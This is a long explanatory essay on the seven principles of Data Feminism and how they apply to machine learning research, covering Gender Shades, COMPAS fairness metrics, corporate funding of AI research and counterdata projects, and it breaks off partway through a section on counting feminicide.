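# Data Feminism: The Seven Principles and Their Use in Machine Learning Research

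## What data feminism is and where it comes from

Data feminism is a way of working with data that examines unequal power and tries to change it. D'Ignazio and Klein (2020) named the approach in *Data Feminism* and defined it as a way of thinking about data that draws on direct experience, a commitment to action and "intersectional feminist thought". They start from the premise that some groups hold far more power than others, and that ordinary data science tends to reinforce the imbalance. A data feminist tries to notice how that happens and then uses data science to shift the balance. MIT Press published the book, which is free to read online.

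Catherine D'Ignazio, who teaches at MIT, spent fifteen years as a freelance software developer and artist. Lauren Klein, of Emory University, worked in software development before turning to early American literature and the history of data visualization. *The Seven Principles of Data Feminism* traces the project to November 2015, when D'Ignazio and Klein were independently preparing to present work on feminist data visualization. A mutual friend put them in touch and they wrote a short paper together. They soon concluded that a chart is the end product of a longer process with its own social and political history, so they widened their subject from charts to all data work. They treat words, stories and sounds as data, as well as numbers, and consider tenants' groups and artists data scientists if they observe systematically.

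The book has a chapter on each of seven principles:

1. Examine power: find out which groups a data system benefits, which it burdens, and how that came about.
2. Challenge power: use data, or refuse to use them, in ways that reduce the imbalance.
3. Elevate emotion and embodiment: treat what people know from feeling, and from living in a body, as knowledge.
4. Rethink binaries and hierarchies: question the categories that sort people, beginning with the division of gender into two.
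5. Embrace pluralism: build knowledge from many perspectives, and give priority to local, Indigenous and first-hand ones.
6. Consider context: before analysing data, ask what unequal social relations produced them.
7. Make labor visible: credit everyone whose work went into a dataset or a system.

A project can be feminist in content (the subject it takes on), form (how it presents data), or process (who takes part).

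### What the authors mean by feminism

*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024), a later paper that applies the principles to artificial intelligence, defines feminism in three parts. The first is a belief in the equality of all genders, not only women and men. The second is organized activity to bring about that equality, which does not yet exist. The third is an intellectual inheritance, mostly from Black feminists in the United States, that directs attention to structural power, meaning the reasons why laws, institutions and customs favour some people and hold others back. Feminism in this sense also covers race, class, disability and geography. Some scholars prefer to speak of "feminisms" because the strands disagree with one another. D'Ignazio and Klein keep the singular for readability and use it for any project that names and challenges sexism or other forms of oppression.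 This breadth makes the term somewhat less precise. A map of evictions can count as feminist without mentioning women, because the definition depends less on a project's subject than on what the project does about power.

The book opens with the example of Christine Darden, a Black mathematician who joined NASA's Langley Research Center in 1967 as one of its "computers", women who performed calculations for the engineers. Darden noticed that men with mathematics credentials went into engineering posts, from which they could rise, while women with the same degrees went into the computing pools and stayed there. The division chief's explanation was that nobody had ever complained. Darden transferred to sonic boom research, but men still won promotion faster. Gloria Champine, a colleague who was working with the centre's Equal Opportunity Office, then compiled statistics on gender and rank and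 showed them in a bar chart to the director of Darden's division, after which Darden was promoted.

In D'Ignazio and Klein's reading, data on many people exposed a pattern that one person's complaint could not, but the chart was probably necessary only because the institution did not trust what Darden already knew. Throughout the book, they ask whose information has to become data before anyone will act on it.

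The approach rests on what *Data Feminism* calls co-liberation, the idea that oppressive systems harm everyone, partly by reducing the quality and validity of research. In projects that the book treats as working for liberation, members of minoritized groups (groups that others have pushed into a less powerful position) lead from the start, and data scientists act as facilitators and guides. *Data Feminism* presents co-liberation as a belief and a commitment, and its definition does not refute the view that privileged groups simply gain from present arrangements. The claim about validity is easier to test, because researchers can check whether leaving people out produces worse data and systems.

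### Intersectionality

Intersectionality is the idea that forms of inequality such as racism and sexism combine, so looking at each one alone does not reveal their joint effect. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in a 1989 law article, prompted by the employment case *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*. In the late 1970s, the Combahee River Collective, a Black feminist group in Boston, had already described the major systems of oppression as "interlocking".

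D'Ignazio and Klein get the facts of the case wrong when they say General Motors refused to hire Emma DeGraffenreid. The company hired her in June 1973 and laid her off the following January, according to the federal appeals court's ruling in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (8th Cir. 1977). She and four other Black women sued over the layoff rule, "last hired-first fired", which made no mention of race or sex. Before 1970 the St. Louis plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor. It had kept women off the assembly line except in the department that made seats, and none of the women there was Black. Between 1970 and 1973 it hired 154 Black women. A recession then cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378, and the layoffs reached workers hired after May 24, 1968. Every Black woman in production except the janitor lost her job.

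The plant had employed Black men and white women, so a comparison by race alone or by sex alone could miss what had happened to Black women. In 1976 the district court ruled that the women could sue for "race discrimination, sex discrimination, or alternatively either, but not a combination of both". It reasoned that a combined claim would amount to a "super-remedy" that the legislators had not intended. The appeal judges did not entirely share this reasoning. They upheld part of the result on other grounds and sent part of the case back. With its facts corrected, the case illustrates intersectionality better than the book's version does, because a neutral-looking rule prolonged the effects of an old exclusion on one group.

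The same thing can happen in a test of a computer system. Suppose a classifier, a model that assigns items to categories, processes 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 900 white women and 900 white men. It makes 20 mistakes on the Black women, none on the Black men, 80 on the white women and 100 on the white men. The error rate is 10% for women (100 of 1,000), men (100 of 1,000), Black people (20 of 200) and white people (180 of 1,800). An auditor who checks gender and race separately will find no disparity, even though the error rate for Black women is 20%.

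*Data Feminism* uses intersectionality partly to improve calculations, but also to describe the forces that act on people as well as their identities. It draws on the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, whose "matrix of domination" divides the workings of oppression into four domains.

### Situated knowledge and standpoint theory

*Situated Knowledges* (Haraway, 1988) addresses what people can know and from what position. Many feminist critics of science had come to treat every scientific claim as a move in a contest for power. This gave them a strong argument against sexist science, but left them unable to say that any account of the world was better than another. Haraway wanted to admit that all knowledge has a history while still seeking faithful accounts of a real world.

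Haraway's solution was to redefine objectivity. She called the usual version the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere", a claim to see without a body or a location, for which nobody can be held accountable. All actual vision, including a satellite's, works through a particular apparatus in a particular place. For Haraway, knowledge becomes objective when the knower says where they stand and answers for what they claim to see from there. She was just as critical of relativism, the position that all viewpoints are equally good, and called it the mirror twin of the view from nowhere because neither ties the speaker to a location. Her argument applies fairly directly to data, since users can easily mistake a dataset for a view from nowhere when it comes without a record of who gathered it, where and for what purpose.

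Standpoint theory goes further and says that some locations are better than others for starting research. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* counts Haraway among its advocates, along with Dorothy Smith, Nancy Hartsock, Collins and the philosopher Sandra Harding. The theory draws on Marx and, before him, Hegel, who asked what the relation of master and slave looks like from the slave's side. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, Harding (1993) contrasted it with a milder position she called spontaneous feminist empiricism, which blamed sexist findings on carelessness and held that stricter use of existing methods would remove them. Harding replied that existing methods catch only the biases on which scientists differ. When the whole profession shares an assumption, no colleague is in a position to object to it. She concluded that research needs questions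 from outside the group, and that the lives of people at the bottom of a social hierarchy are a good source of them. She called the resulting standard "strong objectivity".

Her main example comes from the sociologist Smith. Women do most of the work of caring for bodies and for the places where bodies live. This frees men for abstract work, and the better the women do it, the less those men notice it as work. Sociologists who start from those men's lives will treat it as natural. If they start from the women's lives, they have to ask why this work falls to women and how the economy and the state benefit.

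Neither Harding nor Haraway claimed that oppressed people are always right. Harding held that marginalized lives supply questions, and that the answers often lie in the conduct of people at the centre who make policy. In her view, anyone can start research from those lives, and doing so is necessary for maximizing objectivity but does not guarantee it. Haraway warned against romanticizing the view from below, or claiming to see from it on others' behalf.

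D'Ignazio and Klein claim somewhat more than Haraway's and Harding's ideas support. Their fifth principle says that the most complete knowledge comes from synthesizing many perspectives, whereas Haraway explicitly opposed "holisms built out of summing and subsuming parts". They also say that people with direct experience of inequality know better than the two of them how to address it. That may well be true, but Harding's argument covers only which questions to ask, not what the answers are.

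### The principles in a machine learning project

A machine learning project produces a model, a program that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For example, a team building a filter for abusive comments first decides what counts as abuse and whom the filter should protect. It then gathers data, perhaps a million comments from a website. In annotation, people label some of the comments as abusive or not. In training, an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output mostly agrees with the labels. In evaluation, the team runs the model on labelled comments that were kept out of training and counts the mistakes. At release, the team starts using the filter on real users' comments. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through the same stages, but their training starts with an additional round in which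 they learn to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text.

Klein and D'Ignazio arrange their paper by principle rather than by stage of development, though most of their examples clearly belong to a particular stage. Examining and challenging power apply most to the choice of question, including whether anyone should build the system at all. Considering context applies to data gathering and to training, since the filters that developers use on training text can favour the writing of better-off people. Annotation involves three principles. Rethinking binaries and hierarchies applies to the choice of label categories, and pluralism applies to the choice of whose judgment settles disputed cases. The principle about labor applies to the labelling itself, which people often do for low pay in poorer countries.

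Intersectional comparison belongs in the evaluation stage. Embodied knowledge has also had its best-known success in AI there: Joy Buolamwini, a Black computer scientist, used her own face to show how badly facial recognition software performed. Context matters again at release, because the next user needs to know what the model is fit for. Pluralism is hard to assign to one stage. Klein and D’Ignazio cite Mona Sloane and colleagues' finding that participation often comes too late in the design to change anything, which is a reason to begin it before the research question is fixed.

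### From feminist computing to feminist AI

Klein and D'Ignazio date feminist criticism of AI at least to Alison Adam's 1998 book *Artificial Knowing*, which used feminist theories of knowledge to dispute the idea that AI research of the time dealt with a universal human mind. In human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for people, Shaowen Bardzell's 2010 paper *Feminist HCI* proposed design qualities including pluralism and embodiment, which both reappear among the seven principles. In 2018, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* examined commercial face-analysis systems by gender and skin type together, and it became one of the most widely cited papers in AI ethics.

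By 2020 there was plenty of work on how data amplify inequality. Klein and D'Ignazio describe their contribution as turning the most relevant parts of feminist thought into guidelines for people who work with data. Related work began to appear at FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. In 2021 Leila Marie Hampton brought Black feminism to the conference as a way to analyse algorithmic oppression, and Hancox-Li and Kumar brought feminist theories of knowledge. Such papers remained a small minority there. Outside universities, groups such as Coding Rights in Brazil, IT for Change in India and Pollicy in Uganda took up feminist approaches to technology.

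Klein and D'Ignazio presented *Data Feminism for AI* at the same conference in 2024, because public discussion had moved from data science to AI. They keep the seven principles almost word for word but move rethinking binaries ahead of emotion, which lets them treat the split between reason and emotion as another false binary. The larger change is in the analysis of power. The book touched on corporate interests, but the paper makes them central because, Klein and D'Ignazio argue, companies have since achieved a near-total "capture" of AI research. The paper also adds two possible principles, on environmental impact and consent. It is a position paper without experiments, and it relies on other people's studies and on news reports, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

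### How reviewers received the book

Reviewers liked the book. The reviewer in *American Scientist* (2021) predicted that it would become a touchstone for teaching data science, and admired the authors for posting a draft online for anyone to criticize and adding material that readers suggested. Daniene Byrne, in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2022), found it accessible to lay readers but thought its title might narrow the audience. *Data Stories for/from All* (2022), a review in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, recommended it to everyone, especially people in the technology industry, but acknowledged that humanities scholars might already know its main ideas. None of the three reviewers asked for evidence that teams who follow the principles produce more accurate data or fairer systems.

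The sharpest criticism concerned whether *Data Feminism* met its own standards. The *American Scientist* reviewer found only one visualization in the book that referred explicitly to disability, a mother's record of her daughter's illness, and thought that it broke the disability movement's rule of "nothing about us without us". The book's one standard for addressing prejudice against disabled people was to include non-visual ways of presenting data, but the text did not say whether any blind people had helped to make the examples. The reviewer also wanted more on Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous communities to control data about themselves.

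## Examining power in machine learning research

Under the first principle, researchers work out who holds power around a data system before they try to improve it. In the book's opening chapter, *The Power Chapter*, D'Ignazio and Klein describe power as an arrangement in which some groups have unearned advantages because people like them designed the systems, while other groups have disadvantages because the designers did not have them in mind. They examine power by asking who does the work and who does not, who benefits, whom the system harms or overlooks, and whose goals turn into products. The Turing Way's *Examining Power*, part of an open handbook for researchers, puts the same questions to data scientists. These questions lead to another, about who is missing from the data altogether.

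It is fairly clear that men do most of the work. The chapter cites a report that women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Those figures are old, but the imbalance persists. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, Saudi Arabia has the highest share of women among its leading AI authors and inventors, at 32.3%. The ratio of men to women has stayed flat since 2010 in almost every country the report covers.

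### Tenant screening and missing datasets

Klein and D'Ignazio apply the other questions to housing. Some companies sell American landlords software that predicts whether an applicant will pay the rent, using eviction records, arrest records and credit scores. The software benefits landlords and serves their goal. Applicants are harmed by its mistakes, which are likely because the records are of low quality and reflect a housing market with a long history of racial inequality. Asking who is missing shows that tenants have no comparable way to find out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs, which an accuracy test would not reveal. Cleaner records would improve the scores without correcting this imbalance, so Klein and D'Ignazio want developers to build tools for tenants.

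The example is weaker on the size of the harm because Klein and D'Ignazio give no error rates and do not compare the software with landlords who choose by instinct and may discriminate more. Landlords also have a legitimate interest in being paid. Asking who benefits identifies the interest a system serves, but a researcher still has to judge whether serving it is wrong.

The absent record of landlords' conduct is what the artist Mimi Onuoha calls a missing dataset, one that people might expect to exist because it bears on a pressing social problem, but that nobody has made. Onuoha's *Library of Missing Datasets* (2016) is a filing cabinet of empty folders with labels such as "People excluded from public housing because of criminal records". Onuoha sees the gaps as hints about what a society considers important.

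D'Ignazio and Klein compare two cases. The retailer Target had a statistician build a score that predicted which customers were pregnant from their purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion. Meanwhile, the United States had no national system for tracking complications in childbirth, although it had long tracked hip replacements and heart attacks. Black women in the United States were more than three times as likely as white women to die from pregnancy-related causes. D'Ignazio and Klein attribute the contrast to profit. That explains Target's score well, but public authorities were largely responsible for the missing records, and neglect seems a better explanation for those. In 2018 Congress passed a law to fund uniform data collection on maternal deaths.

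When a dataset about a group of people is missing, machine learning developers have no examples of that group to train a model on. They also have no test cases, so the model's failures on those people never lower its test score.

### The matrix of domination

The structural domain, the first of four in Collins's matrix of domination, consists of laws and policies and the institutions that carry them out. CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company, needed more images of African faces, so it agreed to give the government of Zimbabwe a national face database and surveillance equipment in exchange for them. An agreement between a state and a company determined whose faces the company would use.

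The disciplinary domain covers administration, the rules and routines through which institutions manage people. The book's example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the child welfare office uses a model to predict the risk of child abuse. Virginia Eubanks, who studied it, found that the model draws on records of public services such as Medicaid, drug treatment and mental health programmes. Poor parents leave more of these records than richer parents, who pay for private care, so the model has more data that can count against them. Eubanks writes that it confuses "parenting while poor with poor parenting".

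The hegemonic domain consists of culture, media and ideas. Safiya Umoja Noble described how, in 2016, a Google search for "three Black teenagers" returned police mugshots while one for "three white teenagers" returned cheerful stock photographs. The interpersonal domain is what individuals experience. In a story that the journalist Charles Duhigg told in the *New York Times*, a father in Minneapolis complained to his local Target about the baby-clothes coupons that his teenage daughter was receiving. He then learned that she was pregnant, which the company's model had predicted before she told him.

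The domains overlap, and the matrix doesn't provide a way to measure how much each contributes to an outcome. Its value is mostly practical, because it helps a team that finds a disparity ask whether the cause lies in the model, the office that uses it, or the law the office operates under, and therefore whether retraining the model could help.

### The privilege hazard

D'Ignazio and Klein use "privilege hazard" to mean that people in dominant groups have difficulty noticing problems they do not face. The harm is limited when one person misses a problem, but when most of a profession shares the same background, its members miss the same problems and nobody catches them. In D'Ignazio and Klein's main example, software failed to detect Joy Buolamwini's face until she put on a white mask. They say that no coder, tester or user had found the problem before or even thought to look for it.

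That overstates the case, since Buolamwini's later study shows that researchers had already looked for such bias. It cites 2012 work that found face recognition systems used by American police less accurate for women, Black people and adults under 30. In 2015 the US standards agency, NIST, reported that nine programs for classifying gender all did worse on women. Others had looked for an effect of ethnicity and found none, but they had sorted faces only into Caucasian and non-Caucasian. NIST used country of origin as a stand-in for ethnicity, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. The hazard is easier to see in these categories, which could not have revealed a problem specific to dark-skinned women.

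D'Ignazio and Klein give cases as evidence for the hazard, but they do not compare the faults that different teams catch. Some of their cases also have another explanation. They mention Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which marked down CVs containing the word "women", as one result of a mostly male workforce. But the tool learned this preference from the CVs of past applicants, who were mostly men. A team of women using the same CVs would have got much the same model, though they might have suspected the bias sooner.

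### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made this kind of failure measurable. It examined software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a photographed face as male or female. The study tested the products as they stood in April and May 2017, so its results are now historical. It first examined the image collections that researchers already used for testing. In IJB-A, a US government collection of 500 public figures, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women.

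They therefore built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had relatively many women in parliament and whose populations were towards either the lighter or the darker end of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru counted the three darkest as darker. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance, using the same two categories as the products. The table gives the percentage of faces each product mislabelled.

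| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

All three systems did worst on darker women. D'Ignazio and Klein report that these women were up to forty-four times as likely as lighter men to be misclassified, a ratio that seems to come from dividing IBM's 34.7% error rate for darker women by Face++'s 0.8% for lighter men. The gap in percentage points is the safer figure, because such ratios are unstable when the smaller rate is close to zero. IBM's 0.3% error rate for lighter men, for example, amounts to about one face.

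Overall accuracy hides the problem because it averages over the groups, weighting each by its share of the test set. The Pilot Parliaments set contains about 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men. At Microsoft's error rates, that makes 56, 19, 5 and 0 mistakes, or 80 in 1,270 faces (6.3%). Microsoft could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of 93.7%, even though 70% of the mistakes were on darker women, who made up 21.3% of the faces.

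Overall accuracy hides a group's errors more as the group's share of the test set shrinks. IJB-A is 4.4% darker women, 16.0% darker men, 20.2% lighter women and 59.4% lighter men. If Microsoft's product had kept the same error rate for each group on a test set with that mix, its overall error would have been (0.044 × 20.8) + (0.160 × 6.0) + (0.202 × 1.7) + (0.594 × 0.0), or about 2.2%. Its accuracy would have risen to nearly 98% without any change to the software, though it would still have mislabelled about one darker woman in five.

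Picture quality could also have explained the differences in error rates, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and included both darker and lighter members. In this subset, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter women but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker women. The subset included only about 27 lighter women, so the comparison is small, but it shows the same pattern as the full set.

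*Gender Shades* could not establish why the products failed. The companies did not disclose their training images, and Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that facial shape or styles of hair and dress might matter as well as skin. D'Ignazio and Klein go further and attribute the failure to unbalanced training data. *Gender Shades* measured the imbalance in test collections. The companies may plausibly have trained their products on similar collections, but the study could not confirm this.

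A second audit found improvement at the companies that the first had put under pressure. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them wrongly matched African American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, although the gap varied widely between programs.

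People affected by a product do not always want it to be more accurate. When news of *Gender Shades* spread, an Indigenous veteran of the US Marines wrote on Twitter that they hoped the software would fail on their face too, because police used it at demonstrations. Buolamwini's work covered all four of Collins's domains. The audit belongs to the disciplinary domain. She also made poems and gave talks for the wider culture, advised on legislation, called for a moratorium on police use of facial analysis, and guided students in their own work.

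### What influential papers value

Averaging over all cases is also common in the wider field. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They found that the papers consistently measured performance as correctness averaged over individual predictions, weighting each equally, with no discussion of the choice. As the Microsoft example shows, a large group's good results can then hide a small group's bad ones.

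The six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented some property of the research as desirable. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, coded ten papers together until they agreed completely, and added new values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values. Two people independently coded 40% of the papers and agreed 87% of the time on the values in a sentence. For the values in a paper, however, a stricter statistic that discounts chance agreement was 0.45, which is only moderate. Agreement was higher on whether a paper discussed social need or possible harm.

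Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalization (working on new data or tasks) in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society, 17 mentioned one without explaining the connection, and 15 tried to explain it, four of them rigorously. Ninety-eight mentioned no possible harm, even though some dealt with identifying people in images or swapping faces in video.

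Birhane and colleagues also argue that the field defines these values in ways that favour the already powerful. Efficiency is their best example. Although 84% of the papers valued it, only 15% valued methods that need few resources. Papers usually presented efficiency as a way to train larger models on more data, which most benefits organizations with the most computing power. The argument is harder to make for performance or generalization, which can also help a small clinic or a speaker of a neglected language.

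The counts are more reliable than this interpretation, but they also have limits. The sample covers the most cited papers, which are not typical. Conference papers are short, and whether they mention harm may depend more on what reviewers expected than on what the authors thought. The sample also ends just before NeurIPS began to require broader impact statements, so the 98% figure applies to papers written under earlier rules.

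### Corporate control of AI research

Birhane and colleagues also recorded who employed and funded the researchers. Between 2008–09 and 2018–19, the share of these papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% to 55%. The share with company ties, including funding, rose from 45% to 79%. Figures like these are behind Klein and D'Ignazio's claim that companies have almost completely captured AI research and now decide what data to collect, what questions to ask and which models to train.

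The claim is close to the truth for building leading systems but wrong for published papers. Stanford HAI, using a hand-picked list of notable models, attributes 87 of the 95 released in 2025 to companies alone, five to companies and universities together, and one to a university alone. But universities produced 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and companies produced 11.5%. The number of company-only papers among each year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so its researchers were still publishing jointly with others.

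Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public and non-profit bodies funded 51% of the papers. The company shares are far below the 79% in Birhane and colleagues' study, partly because that study looked only at the most cited papers and counted authors' employers. Acknowledgements also miss undeclared funding and free computing time, so 9% is a minimum.

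Company-funded papers are cited more, with a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. Gnewuch and colleagues also describe company-funded research as insular and biased towards recent work, but both effects look small in their data. Publicly funded papers and unfunded papers favoured citing their own kind more strongly than company-funded papers did. Company-funded papers cited work that was 4.79 years old on average, against 5.03 years for unfunded papers, a difference of about three months.

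None of this shows that the results are skewed. Control over money and machines lets companies influence research, but we can't tell from citation counts whether they have done so. Birhane and colleagues say only that company influence is "consistent with" the values they found. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to many more areas of computing but leaves the link between values and funding to future work. A direct test would compare company-funded and independent studies of the same question, as medical researchers do with drug trials. It would have to allow for the fact that companies may fund different questions.

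Individual cases give mixed evidence about company pressure on research. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research when *Gender Shades* reported that Microsoft's product mislabelled the gender of a fifth of darker-skinned women, so employees can publish findings that embarrass their company. Gebru later left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and Klein and D'Ignazio name her among the researchers the field has pushed out for speaking about harm. These cases suggest that company pressure affects which papers are published more than the results they report.

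The claim of capture is strongest when it concerns the choice of questions, since a field can publish only true results and still neglect tenants or maternal health. Even this claim is hard to test. If independent researchers depend on company models and tools, and share the profession's idea of a good result, a comparison by source of funding could find no difference even though the whole field shared the same bias. This is Harding's point about assumptions that nobody inside a profession is in a position to question. Checking from outside is also getting harder. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so other researchers cannot reproduce the results, whether or not those results are skewed.

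## Challenging power with counterdata, design and refusal

Under the second principle, researchers act on what they have learned about power. In *Collect, Analyze, Imagine, Teach*, the book's second chapter, D'Ignazio and Klein suggest four ways to start: collecting data that institutions neglect, analysing a system to expose its unequal results, imagining a better goal than a fairer version of the same system, and teaching data skills to people the profession leaves out.

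*Data Feminism* illustrates collecting counterdata with a pair of Detroit maps. In 1939 the city's Board of Commerce and the Federal Home Loan Bank Board produced a *Residential Security Map*, which showed high-risk areas for home loans in red. The red areas included all of Detroit's Black neighbourhoods. Lenders who relied on such maps judged a family by the race of its neighbours instead of its own credit, a practice known as redlining.

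The other map, from 1971, is titled *Where Commuters Run Over Black Children on the Pointes-Downtown Track*. Young Black residents made it with white academic geographers in the Detroit Geographic Expedition and Institute, under the local organizer Gwendolyn Warren. At one street corner, white drivers had killed six Black children in six months. Residents knew about the deaths, but nobody published detailed records, so Warren built political contacts who could get the time, place and driver in each death from the police. The map's data are an example of counterdata, which people outside powerful institutions collect about what those institutions fail to record.

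The two maps use much the same technique, but D'Ignazio and Klein see a difference in who made each one and whose interests it served. They do not report whether the 1971 map made the road any safer, so it is good evidence that residents can document a neglected problem but weaker evidence that doing so brings change.

Warren also insisted that the geographers give something back, and they taught free college-credit courses in the neighbourhood. D'Ignazio and Klein's recent example of teaching is Local Lotto, a project in New York high schools from 2012 to 2015. Students learned probability by asking whether the state lottery was good or bad for their neighbourhood. They mapped the shops that sold tickets, interviewed buyers and compared family incomes with where the state spent its lottery profits. At one school, two of 47 students could work out how many combinations were possible in a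 lottery problem before the course, and 21 could afterwards. The project was not compared with an ordinary statistics course, so the political theme may not explain the gain. The white and Asian course designers had planned to discuss income, but their mostly Black and Latino students kept bringing up race, which the teachers felt unprepared to discuss.

### Risk scores and fairness metrics

As an example of analysis that challenges power, D'Ignazio and Klein discuss a study of COMPAS, a program from Northpointe (now Equivant) that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Many American courts use such scores in decisions about bail and sentencing. In 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica checked the scores of about ten thousand defendants in one Florida county against whether they reoffended within two years. COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants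 high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants low risk more often than Black defendants.

COMPAS uses a 137-question form that leaves out race but includes questions about whether a single mother raised the defendant and whether friends or relatives have been arrested. D'Ignazio and Klein regard these questions as stand-ins for race, since 67% of Black children in the United States grow up in single-parent households, compared with 25% of white children.

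Northpointe defended its product with a different measure of fairness, maintaining that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Both sides could be right. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, a program flags 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of those it flags do reoffend. If 500 people in one group reoffend, the program flags 300 of them and 200 others, so it wrongly flags 40% of the 500 who do not reoffend. If 300 people in the other group reoffend, it flags 180 of them and 120 others, so it wrongly flags about 17% of the 700 who do not.

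The flags are equally reliable in the two groups, but people in the first group who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one. As long as some flags are wrong and the groups reoffend at different rates, no program can equalize the share of reoffenders it catches, the reliability of its flags, and the share of non-reoffenders it flags all at once. D'Ignazio and Klein write that the journalists were able to "prove systemic racial bias". The journalists did prove that the errors were distributed unequally between the groups, but calling this bias requires a judgment about which kind of equality matters most. A defender of fairness metrics would add that the metrics make this choice visible, whereas a judge working without a score makes it where others can't see it.

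Angwin's team also found that a woman with a high score was about as likely to reoffend as a man with a medium score. Northpointe's preferred measure, whether a score means the same thing for each group, is the one that exposes this problem.

All of these metrics share the weakness of comparing the scores with recorded crime. Surya Mattu, who worked on the investigation, pointed out that police are more likely to arrest African Americans whether or not they have committed a crime. If arrests are a distorted record of what people did, a program can satisfy any of the metrics and still be wrong about those people. Nobody can discover this from the dataset without knowing how the police work.

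### From ethics to justice

D'Ignazio and Klein therefore want to change the vocabulary of data ethics. They pair six familiar concepts with six they prefer.

| Concepts that "secure power" | Concepts that "challenge power" |
|---|---|
| Ethics | Justice |
| Bias | Oppression |
| Fairness | Equity |
| Accountability | Co-liberation |
| Transparency | Reflexivity (taking responsibility for one's own position) |
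| Understanding algorithms | Understanding history, culture and context |

They argue that the concepts on the left trace injustice to flawed individuals or technology, and so leave its structural causes in place. Their example comes from Virginia Eubanks, who studied the welfare computer system that New York built in the early 1970s. Its designers understood discrimination as personal prejudice. They reduced the role of caseworkers, many of them women of colour who could use their judgment, and put rigid automated rules in their place.

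The book's own examples suggest that "secure power" is too strong a label. ProPublica's analysis of bias and unequal errors prompted a New York City council member to propose a law on algorithms, which took effect in 2018 and created a task force. *Gender Shades* also relied on error rates. D'Ignazio and Klein acknowledge that the concepts they label this way can do good work, and say only that these concepts are inadequate on their own. This milder claim holds up, because a fairness metric can show a court that its software raises twice as many false alarms for one group but can't settle whether courts should jail people based on predictions.

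Equity is harder to defend than the criticism of fairness. Under equality, an institution treats people alike from now on, while under equity it also considers why they start from unequal positions. MIT excluded women for decades, and the designer Sasha Costanza-Chock suggests that an entering class that made up for history might be 90% women and people of colour. A defender of equality would object that the applicants who gained would not be the people MIT had turned away, and that those who lost would not have excluded anyone. The 90% is also a numerical target, so an institution that replaced fairness with equity would still need metrics.

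D'Ignazio and Klein use Our Data Bodies, a project led by five women with community organizations in three American cities, to show what imagining a different goal produces. The team had planned to study data profiling but switched to surveillance because residents raised it as a problem. It then published a *Digital Defense Playbook* of activities and advice. D'Ignazio and Klein would judge such projects by how much trust they build, how far powerful people share resources and how much each side learns. They call these outcomes "entirely measurable" but offer no scale for them.

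They also see two dangers in relying on proof. Institutions that benefit from the status quo can always dismiss data as too sparse or too messy, and the communications researcher Candice Lanius has argued that powerful people accept anecdotes from people like themselves but demand statistics from everyone else. A long series of figures about a group's suffering can also reduce the group to its problems. Both dangers arise in the case D'Ignazio has studied most closely.

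### Counting feminicide

Feminicide, or femicide, is the gender-related killing of women and girls. Many Latin American activists prefer "feminicide" because it draws attention to the state's part in letting the killings continue. Official counts are poor. *Understudied and underaddressed*, an article on gaps in femicide research, reports that records for four in ten killings of women lack details needed to classify the death, such as the relationship between victim and killer. The United States has no separate crime of femicide, and *Femicide in the United States* notes that the FBI based its estimate of 4,970 murdered women and girls in 2021 on data from fewer than 63% of police agencies.

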